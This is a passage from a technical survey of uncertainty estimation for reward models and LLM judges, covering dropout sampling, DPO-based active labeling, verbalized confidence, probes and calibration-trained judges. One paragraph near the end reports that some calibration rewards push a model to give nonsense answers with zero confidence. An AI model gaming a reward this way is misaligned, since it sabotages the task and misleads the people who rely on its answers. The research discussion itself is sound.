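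Yang and colleagues (2023) instead choose λ by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training labels averaged over the weights the prior allows. This penalises priors that are too tight to fit the labels and priors so loose that most of their weights fit badly. It requires no validation set, which is useful when labels are scarce, but it relies on the model being roughly correct. The left-out-topic test for small heads is also a good check on the chosen λ.

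### Turning the variance into probabilities

If a reward difference has mean m and variance v, the average preference probability is approximately

σ(m / √(1 + πv/8)).

For m = 2, a variance of 1 lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.84. Xu and colleagues use the same kind of scaling, with an adjustable constant in place of π/8. The scaling moves predictions towards 0.5 but never changes the predicted winner.

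It is important to keep v separate when choosing what to label, because the scaled prediction mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. To estimate the variance of the preference probability, one can draw a thousand values from a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, apply σ to each and compute the variance of the results, without running the backbone again.

### Refitting after the backbone changes

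The derivation assumes that θ̂ minimizes the loss, but reward-model training often stops after one pass through the data, before the head converges. Freezing the backbone, storing the embedding differences and refitting the head until the loss stops falling fixes this. For a linear head, the refit is ordinary logistic regression, which has a single minimum and takes little time.

H is also valid only for the backbone that produced the embeddings. Whenever the backbone changes, a developer has to recompute the embeddings of all the training answers, refit the head and rebuild H. The same applies to Gaussian-process heads. Xu and colleagues compute the matrix in a separate pass after training, but the implementation in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* computes it during the last epoch, when the backbone may still be changing.

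If the backbone changes only slightly between rounds, fully rebuilding H every time may not be worth the compute. A developer can instead re-embed a few hundred candidate pairs, compute their variances with the old H, and compare the ranking with the one from before the update. Large changes in the ranking mean the old H is out of date, but a stable ranking is weaker evidence that it is still accurate, so H should be fully rebuilt occasionally.

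## Dropout sampling

Dropout sampling needs neither a curvature matrix nor extra heads. It reuses dropout, a common safeguard against overfitting that switches off random units in a network at every training step. Developers normally turn dropout off once training ends, but here they leave it on:

1. Train the reward model with dropout, so that each affected unit outputs zero with probability p. The software usually divides the surviving outputs by 1 − p, which keeps their average the same.
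2. To score a comparison, draw a random mask, which sets the units that are off, and compute the rewards of both answers with that mask.
3. Repeat with K different masks.
4. Take the standard deviation of the K reward differences, or convert each difference to a preference probability and take the variance.

Published versions use 20 or 30 masks, which gives the variance a relative sampling error of about 32% or 26%.

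Both answers need to be scored with the same dropout mask. Suppose one unit depends only on the prompt and adds 5 to both rewards. With p = 0.1 and a separate mask for each answer, that unit alone gives the reward difference a standard deviation of 2.4, although it has no bearing on which answer is better.

### The Bayesian reading

An exact Bayesian method would average predictions over all possible weights, in proportion to their posterior probability. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) considers a much smaller family of distributions, in which each draw is the same learned weight matrices with random columns set to zero. The paper shows that training with dropout and weight decay approximately finds the member of this family closest to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process. Each dropout mask then gives a draw from an approximate posterior, and the spread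 of predictions across masks estimates epistemic uncertainty.

Gal and Ghahramani illustrated dropout sampling with about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Far beyond the training period, an ordinary network confidently predicted an implausible value. With dropout left on, the prediction was still implausible, but the spread across samples was wide enough to show that it was uncertain. The width of the spread depended on the architecture. For a network with a different activation function, they plotted eight standard deviations instead of two to make the spread visible.

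### Where to put the dropout

When dropout acts throughout the network, K masks require K full passes because each mask changes the input to every later layer. When dropout acts only before the final layer, the backbone runs once per answer because all K masks act on the same stored embedding.

Applying dropout throughout the network can capture uncertainty in earlier layers, but sharing a mask between two answers becomes harder. Standard software draws new masks for every token, and the two answers rarely have the same length. A developer would have to draw one mask per layer and reuse it for every token of both answers. This also fits the Bayesian interpretation of dropout better, since one mask should correspond to one set of weights.

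Dropout before the final layer, like other small heads, can't separate answers with equal embeddings.

### Why more labels need not reduce the spread

A linear head makes the main objection easy to see. Let θ be its weights and d the difference between the two answers' embeddings, so that unit i contributes θᵢdᵢ to the reward difference. With dropout on, the contribution is θᵢdᵢ/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p, and zero otherwise. Its average is still θᵢdᵢ, and its variance is (θᵢdᵢ)² p/(1 − p). Since the units switch off independently, the variance of the reward difference is

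p/(1 − p) · Σ(θᵢdᵢ)².

If ten units contribute 0.3 each and p = 0.1, the reward difference is 3 and the standard deviation is about 0.32. The formula does not include the number of training comparisons, so labels can affect the standard deviation only by changing θ.

Osband and colleagues prove a version of this for any network. If developers duplicate the whole dataset, the average training loss stays the same, so the best weights and the spread across masks stay the same too. They admit that this case is somewhat contrived, but the same thing happens, more realistically, when four times as many raters vote on the same pairs and split in the same proportions. In the earlier Laplace example, going from 100 votes to 400 would halve the standard deviation for the familiar pair, from 0.20 to 0.10, but the dropout spread wouldn't change.

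The dropout spread depends instead on how many units share the work:

| Units behind a reward difference of 3 | Contribution of each | Standard deviation at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Training with dropout favours the lower rows, because the loss rises whenever a mask removes a unit the network relies on. *Stochastic Neural Networks with Infinite Width are Deterministic* (2022) proves that an optimized network with an infinitely wide dropout layer has zero variance on its training set. So training can shrink the spread, but in a wide layer it can do so even with few labels.

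Dropout's uncertainty estimate can stay high no matter how many labels are added. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) shows this for networks with a single input that dropout can remove. If the standard deviation is below ε at two points, the average outputs there can differ by at most 2ε√(2/p), where p is the probability of dropping the input. With p = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, that is 0.89, so if the averages differ by more, the standard deviation must be at least 0.1 at one of the points. A reward model's embedding has thousands of units, so this limit matters mainly when a judgment depends on only a few of them.

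Unfamiliar features are a bigger problem for choosing what to label. In the example from the discussion of epinets, the training comparisons differ only in the first of two features. Suppose the head learns a weight of 3 for that feature, and weight decay pulls the other weight to zero. At p = 0.1, the standard deviation is 1 for a pair that differs by one unit of the familiar feature and 0 for a pair that differs by one unit of the unfamiliar one. It should be larger for the unfamiliar pair, but a selection rule based on it would keep sending raters the familiar pairs.

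### Replies to the objection

*Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (2018) argues that dropout noise is part of the prior, so it is natural for its rate to stay fixed as data arrive, whereas a posterior would narrow. This is a reasonable defence of dropout as a Bayesian model, but reinterpreting the noise doesn't change the spread across masks, so it doesn't help someone who wants to use that spread to find missing labels.

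Another reply is to tune the dropout rate. *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018), which traces the objection to a 2016 paper by Ian Osband, attributes the problem to the fixed rate and notes that tuning it takes a lot of computation. A method called Concrete Dropout learns the rate during training, so the rate can fall as data accumulate. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation, but point out that there is still no guarantee of how close the result is to exact Bayesian inference.

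Tuning the dropout rate p helps less with labeling than with calibration. In the linear head, lowering p from 0.1 to 0.01 divides every standard deviation by 3.3 if the weights stay the same. The comparisons keep the same ranking by uncertainty, so the choice of which ones to label doesn't change. Retraining at the new rate may change the weights and therefore the ranking, but a single rate for the whole layer doesn't account for a shortage of labels on one topic.

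A better defence is that deep networks don't behave like a linear head. The spread of their predictions can grow with distance from the data, as it did in the carbon dioxide example, and dropout sampling reduced the number of labels needed in the earlier BERT experiments. The objection therefore shows only that dropout can fail badly.

### Dropout under direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats the policy's own probabilities as a reward:

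r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the policy before preference training, and β controls how strongly training holds π near π₀. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. An answer thus gets a high reward if preference training has made it more likely. DPO puts this reward into the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

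Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, added a dropout layer with p = 0.05 near the end of the language model and fine-tuned the model with it before starting DPO. They also tried epinets, which performed about as well in initial studies but needed more memory.

The method computes the mean and standard deviation of each token's log-probability across dropout masks. The version for existing datasets bounds an answer's reward by the sum of the token means, plus or minus four times the sum of the token standard deviations. Adding standard deviations is correct only if the tokens' errors are perfectly correlated. For 100 tokens with a standard deviation of 0.02 each, the sum is 2, but the standard deviation of the total would be 0.2 if the errors were independent. The method may therefore overstate the uncertainty of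 long answers. *RewardUQ* avoids this by computing the whole answer's reward under each mask and taking the spread of those rewards.

The main version chooses 32 prompts from each batch of 96:

1. For each prompt, the current policy writes several answers.
2. The software computes upper and lower bounds on each answer's chance of beating an answer from π₀.
3. It takes the highest upper bound among the answers, subtracts the highest lower bound, and keeps the 32 prompts with the largest gaps.
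4. For each of those prompts, the labeler compares the answer with the highest upper bound with a random answer from π₀.

Mehta and colleagues ran eight experiments with GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B. They used GPT-4o-mini to supply the labels and GPT-4o to judge the resulting policies. Their method beat random selection fairly consistently late in training, and they report gains of more than 13% over baselines. But the results were noisy and came from few training seeds.

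The comparison also doesn't show how much the uncertainty estimate helped, because the method favours promising answers as well as uncertain prompts, and the main experiments had no baseline that picked promising answers without dropout. In a separate experiment on existing comparisons, Mehta and colleagues chose prompts only by the dropout variance of the answers' log-probabilities. This did worse than their full rule, so performance depended on the selection rule as well as the uncertainty estimate.

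Mehta and colleagues checked the estimates on 20,560 clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Log-probabilities varied most across masks for incorrect answers, less for correct answers (at least when the model gave an answer), and very little for a blank answer when the model left the clue blank. They conclude that this variation is at least correlated with the model's knowledge.

I would expect much of this pattern even if dropout measured nothing about knowledge.

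If a token's probability is near 1, its log-probability usually stays near zero under any dropout mask, while an unlikely token's log-probability can change a lot. Low variance may therefore only mean that the model assigned the answer a high probability. A better test would compare correct and incorrect answers of equal probability and length. The check also used the model before preference training, so it tested factual knowledge rather than human preferences.

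### Comparisons with ensembles

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) includes an early comparison of dropout and ensembles for preference learning. Shin, Dragan and Brown trained small reward networks on comparisons between recorded stretches of movement in simulated control tasks, such as steering a ball through a maze. They compared seven separately trained networks with one network that had dropout on its last layer and 30 masks. One of their rules for choosing which pair to label, called disagreement, was to pick the pair where the networks or masks were most evenly split over the winner.

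Shin and colleagues then trained policies on the learned rewards. On the five tasks where a good reward mattered most, ensemble disagreement led to better policies than random selection in four, while dropout disagreement did so in only one. Dropout also did worse than random selection in one of the mazes when six volunteers provided the labels. But each simulated result averaged only three seeds, and dropout did better than ensembles when they switched to another reinforcement learning algorithm.

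The accuracy of the reward models is clearer evidence. After ten rounds of labeling, average accuracy on held-out pairs across six tasks was 86.1% with random selection, 90.9% with dropout disagreement and 91.2% with ensemble disagreement. Dropout was therefore nearly as good as an ensemble at choosing informative comparisons, and the large differences between policies probably had other causes.

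These simulated labels had no noise, however. As with MNLI in the BERT experiments, a simple margin rule might therefore have worked well too.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested dropout on a reward model based on Llama 3, using three datasets with ratings of individual answers. The researchers used each uncertainty method to select the half of the test answers with the lowest estimated uncertainty, then measured how well the model predicted those answers' ratings. On HelpSteer, the share of variation in ratings that the model explained (R²) was 0.357 for a random half, 0.369 with dropout, 0.395 with an ensemble and 0.543 with the paper's own method. Dropout had the lowest R² of the uncertainty methods on all three datasets.

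Dropout looks better by squared error, which fell from 0.611 to 0.437 on HelpSteer, nearly matching the ensemble. The two measures give different results because dropout picked answers with less varied ratings, which are easier to predict. The test doesn't show whether dropout would choose useful comparisons to label.

### Backbones trained without dropout

Gal and Ghahramani's argument applies to networks trained with dropout, but developers train many large language models without it. These models' configuration files often set the dropout rate to zero, in which case all K scores are identical even in training mode.

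Setting a positive dropout rate by hand produces a spread of predictions, but that spread has no Bayesian justification. The network was not trained with dropped units, and the resulting errors can build up from layer to layer. The spread then measures how sensitive the network is to dropped units, which may have little to do with where labels are missing. A warning sign is that the average prediction across masks is less accurate on held-out comparisons than the prediction with dropout off.

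It is safer to add dropout before the head and train the head with it, or to fine-tune the whole model with dropout on, as Mehta and colleagues did. They found that the added dropout layer did not hurt performance during fine-tuning. *RewardUQ* searched over dropout rates of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 and never selected 0.01.

### Checking whether the spread reflects the data

The absolute size of the spread means little because it depends on the dropout rate p. Raising p from 0.05 to 0.1 multiplies every standard deviation in a linear head by 1.45 if the weights stay the same. A fixed cutoff, such as sending every pair with a standard deviation above 0.5 to raters, therefore needs resetting whenever the rate changes.

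To test whether ranking comparisons by their spread is informative, a developer can add a few thousand labels on one topic, retrain at the same dropout rate, and measure the spread on new comparisons from that topic and from others. If the spread reflects missing data, it should shrink mainly on that topic. If it barely changes, or changes equally on all topics, it mostly reflects the dropout rate and how computation is distributed across the network's units.

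Dropout sampling may select much the same pairs as the margin rule. When the reward difference has about the same spread s for every pair, the variance of the preference probability is roughly s²σ′(m)², where m is the reward difference with dropout off. Ranking by this variance gives the same order as ranking by how close m is to zero. A developer can pick 500 pairs by each method and count the overlap. If the two sets are nearly identical, the masks add almost no information beyond a single score.

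## Confidence reported by generative judges

The estimators described so far apply to models that output a number. A generative judge is a language model that writes a verdict on two answers, often after several paragraphs of reasoning. It has no reward head to copy or perturb, and many of the best judges run on their developers' servers, where outsiders can't see the weights. Four common ways to get a confidence from such a judge are to ask it for a number, read the probability of the verdict token, sample several verdicts and count how many agree, or fit a small probe to the judge's internal activations.

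### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to ask the judge in the prompt for a confidence from 0 to 100 along with its verdict. This verbalized confidence needs only the text of the reply, so it works with any judge. It became popular after *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested it on factual questions with ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude. The models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the share of samples that gave the same answer, often with about half the calibration error.

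Judges tend to overstate their confidence. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, compared eight judges' stated confidence with human preferences and found an ECE between 0.09 and 0.22. Some of this overconfidence probably comes from RLHF. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct, which trains the policy to sound sure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, add that chat models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own. A judge that has just written its verdict is in that position, so it may help to start a new conversation, present the verdict as someone else's, and ask for the confidence there.

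The confidence a judge reports also depends on the wording of the prompt. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, added a warning that the judge had been consistently overconfident in past evaluations. On fact-checking tasks, the warning lowered calibration error by an average of 4.5 percentage points for five older models and 3.6 points for five newer ones. Asking the judge to argue for both verdicts as well gave a similar improvement, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the error fell from 9.1% to 3.3%.

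These are useful gains for one or two extra lines of prompt. But every judge got the same warning regardless of its track record, so the stated confidence must partly reflect the tone of the instructions. Anyone who edits the prompt should therefore check the calibration again. Hsiao's judges also rated one text at a time, so the size of the gain may differ when judges compare pairs.

### Reading the probability of the verdict

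A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the judge has to write "A" or "B" at a fixed place, a developer can read both probabilities there and compute p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)).

This requires the model's weights or a service that returns token probabilities, and fewer services now return these. According to Hsiao, Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, and Google's Gemini models stopped with version 3.0 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations, and for at most five tokens at each position.

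The typical failure comes from the written reasoning. Once the judge has written that answer B is more accurate, the probability of the verdict "B" is close to 1, even if the reasoning began with serious doubts. Radharapu and colleagues tested how well token probabilities separate right verdicts from wrong ones on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one is objectively correct. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 50%. Five of the seven judges scored below 52%, and the best scored 64%.

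*Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wagner, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) uses this dependence on the reasoning to estimate uncertainty. The method has the judge write an argument for each possible verdict, then measures the probability of every verdict after each argument. If one verdict stays likely even after an argument for another, the method labels it low in uncertainty. If the probability follows whichever argument the judge has just read, the label is high uncertainty. With n possible verdicts this takes n + n² calls, or six for a choice between two answers.

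### Counting agreement across samples

Another method is to run the judge several times, with enough randomness that its reasoning varies, and use the share of samples that agree as the confidence. This needs only the judge's text output, but it multiplies the compute by the number of samples. Radharapu and colleagues got their best calibration with ten samples and saw little improvement beyond that. Even ten samples give only a rough estimate. If the judge picks A 60% of the time, the share in ten samples has a standard error of 0.15, so 6–4 and 8–2 splits are hard to tell apart.

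The main weakness is that a judge can make the same mistake every time. A judge that always prefers the longer answer will agree with itself in all ten samples. Radharapu and colleagues found that Llama judges were overconfident by this measure and Qwen judges were often underconfident, so a developer would need labels to know which way to correct the error.

### Fitting a probe to the judge's activations

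A probe is a small model that predicts from a judge's internal activations whether its verdict is right. Radharapu and colleagues fit one as follows:

1. Run the judge on about 4,000 pairs with a known human preference or a known correct answer.
2. Save the activations of a middle layer at the last token.
3. Fit a linear map from the activations to 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong, minimising the squared error.
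4. For a new verdict, apply the map and clip the result to between 0 and 1.

The method needs the judge's weights and a labeled dataset, but only one run of the judge per pair. The prompt also instructs the judge to express any uncertainty in its reasoning, so the probe can detect that too.

Half the training pairs had human preferences as labels, and half had objectively correct answers. The table gives the ECE for two judges on held-out preference pairs and on two benchmarks that the probe had not seen:

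| Judge | Test | Stated confidence | Agreement across ten samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Human preferences | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| Qwen 32B | Human preferences | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| Llama 70B | JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 32B | JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| Llama 70B | RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B | RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

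The probe did well on JudgeBench but badly on RewardBench, where the two judges were right about 89% and 94% of the time. Radharapu and colleagues explain that the probe was too cautious on this easier benchmark. Stated confidence looked good there mainly because a judge that is nearly always right can't be very overconfident.

The probe improved calibration much more than it improved the ranking of verdicts. On JudgeBench, its AUROC was 71.2% for Qwen 32B, compared with 69.2% for stated confidence, and 58.1% for Llama 70B, compared with 58.0%. The ranking matters for choosing which verdicts people should check, and the probe's ranking was barely better than the one from stated confidence.

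Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026) report clearer gains in ranking in *VERA*. They group past judgments by verdict and, within each group, subtract the average activation of the wrong judgments from that of the right ones. A new judgment gets a high score if its activation points in the same direction as this difference. Without this grouping, the score could detect ties instead of errors if, for example, the judge is wrong more often when it declares a tie. Across two tasks and two sizes of Qwen3 model, the score separated right from wrong judgments better than stated confidence or token probabilities did.

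Both kinds of probe go out of date when developers retrain the judge, because its activations change.

### One pair, four confidences

Suppose a user asks whether a tenant can end a lease early. Answer A is short and general. Answer B is longer and cites a specific law. The judge prefers B, and the four methods give these confidences:

| Method | Confidence in B | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
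| Asking for a number | 0.90 | The judge's own statement of how likely its verdict is to be right |
| Verdict token | 0.99 | How likely the judge is to write "B" after this particular reasoning |
| Ten samples | 0.60 | How often the judge's reasoning leads to B |
| Probe | 0.55 | How often verdicts with similar activations were right |

The reasoning includes praise for B's citation of a law in six of the ten samples and criticism of B's length in the other four. Each verdict is almost certain given the reasoning before it, so the average probability of "B" over all ten samples is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60. Averaging the verdict token's probability over samples with different reasoning therefore gives about the same result as counting votes.

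A developer who sends raters every pair with a confidence below 0.7 would send this pair under two of the methods but not the other two. None of the four numbers shows whether the cited law exists.

### Why a stated 60% is ambiguous

Suppose two judges report 60% confidence in answer A. One has learned from many similar pairs that about 60% of raters prefer A. The other assigns a 60% probability to a law cited in A being real. Every rater will prefer A if the law is real and B if it isn't.

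The judge that predicts a split has only aleatoric uncertainty. One careful label would resolve the other judge's uncertainty about the law, which is entirely epistemic.

Asking a judge how likely its verdict is to be correct is often ambiguous too. If raters split 60–40 and the judge has learned this, there is a 60% chance that the next rater agrees with its verdict but a nearly 100% chance that most raters do, and either number is a reasonable answer. Asking what share of raters would prefer response A is clearer.

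The judge could then give a second number for how sure it is of that share. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tested this idea with 500 imaginary three-sided dice whose true biases the experimenter knew. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-terra, read a description of each die, predicted how often each side would come up, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The error is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities, and can range from 0 to 2:

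| Information in the description | Average error | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 14.8 |

The model reported its highest confidence when it had no information, and low confidence when its predictions were almost perfect. With no information it predicted equal probabilities, and the high confidence may have meant that this was the sensible guess, not that it was accurate. Either way, the reported confidence was useless for finding errors. The result comes from one model and one prompt design, and dice are very different from human preferences, but the failure is worrying because the task is so simple.

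### What repeated and altered questions can show

Repeated sampling measures how stable the judge's verdict is, not how divided raters are. If raters split 60–40 in favour of A and the judge reliably predicts the majority view, ten samples from the judge will all favour A. The samples will also agree if the judge has a fixed bias.

When the samples differ, their reasoning may suggest why. In the lease example, they differ on whether detail is worth the extra length, and raters might well disagree about that too. If they had differed on whether the law exists, missing knowledge would be the more likely cause. This is only a rough guide, since the written reasoning may not reflect what determined the verdict.

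Swapping the order of the answers is more informative. The pair is the same, so any change in the judge's probability for A comes from a flaw in the judge, not a split among raters. Suppose the probability for A is 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. Averaging gives 0.65 and removes some of the bias, but a developer should also store the gap of 0.5, because the average doesn't show it. A small gap is only weak evidence that the judge is right, since many errors have nothing to do with order.

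Rewording the prompt is a similar test, and passing it is also weak evidence that the predictions are accurate. In Lail's experiment, three versions of the prompt produced nearly identical predictions for the dice with no information (standard deviation 0.0002), but the average error was 0.53.

Using several judges is the closest equivalent to an ensemble of reward models. If each judge predicts the share of raters who prefer A, the law of total variance can separate disagreement among raters from epistemic uncertainty. Predictions of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 suggest that raters are split. Predictions of 0.95, 0.1 and 0.75 have the same average, but 0.13 of the total variance of 0.24 is epistemic. If the judges only give verdicts, the two sources cannot be separated, because either could produce a 2–1 vote.

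As with ensembles of reward models, it is better to use judges from different developers, though they may still share errors. They may also disagree partly because their developers trained them on different raters' tastes.

### Using labels to decide how far to trust the judge

Lail also proposes a way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty without relying on the judge's stated confidence. The judge predicts the share q of raters who prefer A, and a small regression estimates how many real labels that prediction is worth. Call this number the trust, λ. If n raters have already labeled the pair, the updated estimate m is the average of the judge's prediction and their votes, with weights λ and n. The epistemic variance is then

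m(1 − m) / (λ + n + 1).

Three pairs can all have an estimate of 60% but very different uncertainty:

| Trust in the judge | Labels so far | Standard deviation of the estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 0.20 |
| 5 | 3 for A, 2 for B | 0.15 |
| 100 | None | 0.05 |

The regression learns λ from existing labels, using features such as how close the pair's embedding is to those of labeled pairs. This is sensible because it evaluates the prediction by its record on similar cases.

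On the dice, the epistemic estimate had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the true error and only 0.08 with the true disagreement. However, the regression's inputs included how much information each description contained, which is rarely available for real answers. The entropy of the predicted shares, a much simpler measure, had a correlation of 0.57 with the error.

The second test used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs with 100 human labels each. Each method chose a tenth of the items for extra labels, and Lail measured how much these labels reduced the error in the predicted shares. Ranking by epistemic uncertainty removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for entropy, 8.1 for stated confidence and 8.3 for random choice. But choosing the items with the fewest labels removed 14.3, which is not significantly worse.

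The regression assigned nearly the same trust to every item, equivalent to about five labels, so its ranking depended mostly on how many labels each item already had. This is a serious limitation for reward modeling, where most candidate pairs have no labels. The method must then rely on differences in trust, which this experiment barely tested.

### Training a judge to predict how raters split

Instead of correcting a judge's probabilities afterwards, developers can train it to state better ones. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, train a judge to write the probability that a rater prefers answer B. When each pair has several votes, they fine-tune the judge to write the observed share. When it has only one, they use reinforcement learning with the reward

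1 − (p − y)²,

where p is the probability the judge writes and y is 1 if the rater chose B and 0 otherwise. If 60% of raters prefer B, writing 0.6 earns an average reward of 0.76, while writing 1 earns only 0.60. The judge can thus learn how raters split even though it never sees two votes on the same pair.

Li and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B judges on 1,000 pairs with ten votes each. This is the mean squared difference between the judge's probability and the observed share:

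| Method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no training | 0.126 | 0.182 |
| Agreement across 30 samples | 0.122 | 0.184 |
| Verdict-token probability | 0.116 | 0.178 |
| Verdict-token probability with temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| Fine-tuning on shares, 5,000 pairs with ten votes each | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| Reinforcement learning, 50,000 pairs with one vote each | 0.076 | 0.089 |

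Sampling the judge thirty times was hardly better than having it state its confidence once, which fits the point that a judge's agreement with itself differs from agreement among raters. Reinforcement learning worked best, but for Gemma the gain over temperature scaling was modest, and temperature scaling had a slightly lower ECE (0.083 compared with 0.088). Li and colleagues conclude that a labeling budget is better spent on single votes for many pairs than on ten votes each for fewer pairs. That is plausible, but the two settings also used different training methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spreading out the votes.

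The bigger caveat is that the votes came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing randomly chosen personas, so their spread may differ a lot from that of real people. The trained Gemma judge agreed with human verdicts 73% of the time on PandaLM, a benchmark outside its training data, beating GPT-4. This shows that its verdicts carry over to human judgments, but doesn't test whether its probabilities match how people split.

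A probability of 60% from such a judge is an estimate of how raters divide. It does not measure epistemic uncertainty, which a developer could estimate by training several such judges as LoRA adapters and computing the variance of their probabilities.

### Training a model to state its chance of being right

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, train a model to answer a question and then state a confidence p. The reward is 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the answer is correct with probability q, the expected reward is 2pq − p². This is highest when p = q, where it equals q², so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right and by making that chance as high as possible.

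On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. Guo and colleagues did not test the method on judging, where the correct verdict is often a matter of taste.

They also call wrong answers "epistemic" if the confidence is above 0.5 and "aleatoric" if it is lower. This use of the terms is confusing, because a model that reports low confidence when it doesn't know a fact still lacks knowledge that more training data could supply.

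*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that some rewards for accuracy and calibration encourage a model to answer wrongly on purpose so that its stated confidence is accurate. For example, if the reward is 1 minus the squared gap between confidence and correctness, a model with a 70% chance of being right gets 0.79 on average by giving its best answer and stating 70% confidence. It can get 1 by writing nonsense and stating zero confidence. Under Guo and colleagues' reward, the nonsense answer gets 0 and the honest one averages 0.49. Li and colleagues' judge can't use this trick because it predicts a rater's choice, which it can't change.

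### Calibration while a policy trains against the judge

Most tests of judges use fixed sets of answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, instead measured a judge's calibration while reinforcement learning trained a policy to score well with it. Their judge is a language model with about 26 billion parameters and a trained head that outputs a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question, without writing any text. It is therefore a cross between a generative judge and an ordinary reward model. It scores an answer to a maths problem in three steps:

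1. It gives the probability p that the final answer is correct.
2. It does so again with the options in reverse order, and the software averages the two results.
3. The software converts the average to σ(a · log(p / (1 − p)) + b), with a and b fitted on 1,024 labeled answers from other models.

The fitted values were a = 1.04 and b = −0.56, so a raw probability of 0.80 becomes 0.71. The correction never changes the order of the scores, but it changes which answers look most uncertain, because a raw probability of 0.63 becomes 0.50.

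The comparison judge used the same base model and the same kind of correction, but its scores came from the probabilities of the option tokens. Over 100 training steps, a policy with 1.7 billion parameters produced 25,600 answers. The new judge had an ECE of 0.074 on these answers, compared with 0.141 for the token probabilities. The new judge's average score stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy, so there was no sign that the policy had learned to inflate its scores.

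Better calibration did not clearly produce a better policy. Accuracy on a standard maths test rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the new judge and to 75.5% with the token probabilities, but the gap between the two methods is within the margin of error. Training on the true answers gave 76.9%.

The calibration was also worse on hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained another policy on the 1,758 problems that the original policy usually failed. The judge gave this policy's answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. It still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 89%.

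A similar problem appeared on a fixed code benchmark. Only 74% of the answers to which the uncorrected judge gave a confidence above 0.9 were right. Refitting a and b on 100 labeled code answers lowered the ECE from 0.142 to 0.090.

The study covers one training run per reward, on maths problems, with a judge built by Agnihotri and Kapoor's own company. The policy was much smaller than the judge and trained for only 100 steps, so a stronger policy might find errors that this one missed. Since each maths answer is either right or wrong, the experiment can't show how the method handles pairs on which raters disagree.

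### Judges and scalar reward models on unfamiliar tasks

Advocates usually argue that judges generalise better than scalar reward models because they can apply general knowledge and written instructions to tasks with no preference data. Xu, Lu and colleagues sent their reward model's uncertain pairs to a stronger judge for the same reason.

Agnihotri and Kapoor's results support the argument only for some tasks. They compared their judge with Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. The judge was better at recognising correct answers across five subjects, with an AUROC of 81% compared with 71%, and more accurate on JudgeBench (78.0% vs. 74.4%). The scalar model was more accurate on two benchmarks closer to its training data, RM-Bench (95.1% vs. 89.1%) and RewardBench 2 (89.4% vs. 85.2%). The judge is three times larger, which may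 explain part of its advantage on correctness.

A judge may give accurate verdicts on a task but state unreliable probabilities. Before relying on a judge's confidence in a new domain, a developer should label at least a hundred pairs from that domain, then check the confidence's calibration and how well it separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Rescaling can usually fix poor calibration, but if the confidence barely separates right verdicts from wrong ones, the developer needs a different signal to choose which pairs people should label.

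## What each estimator costs to train and run

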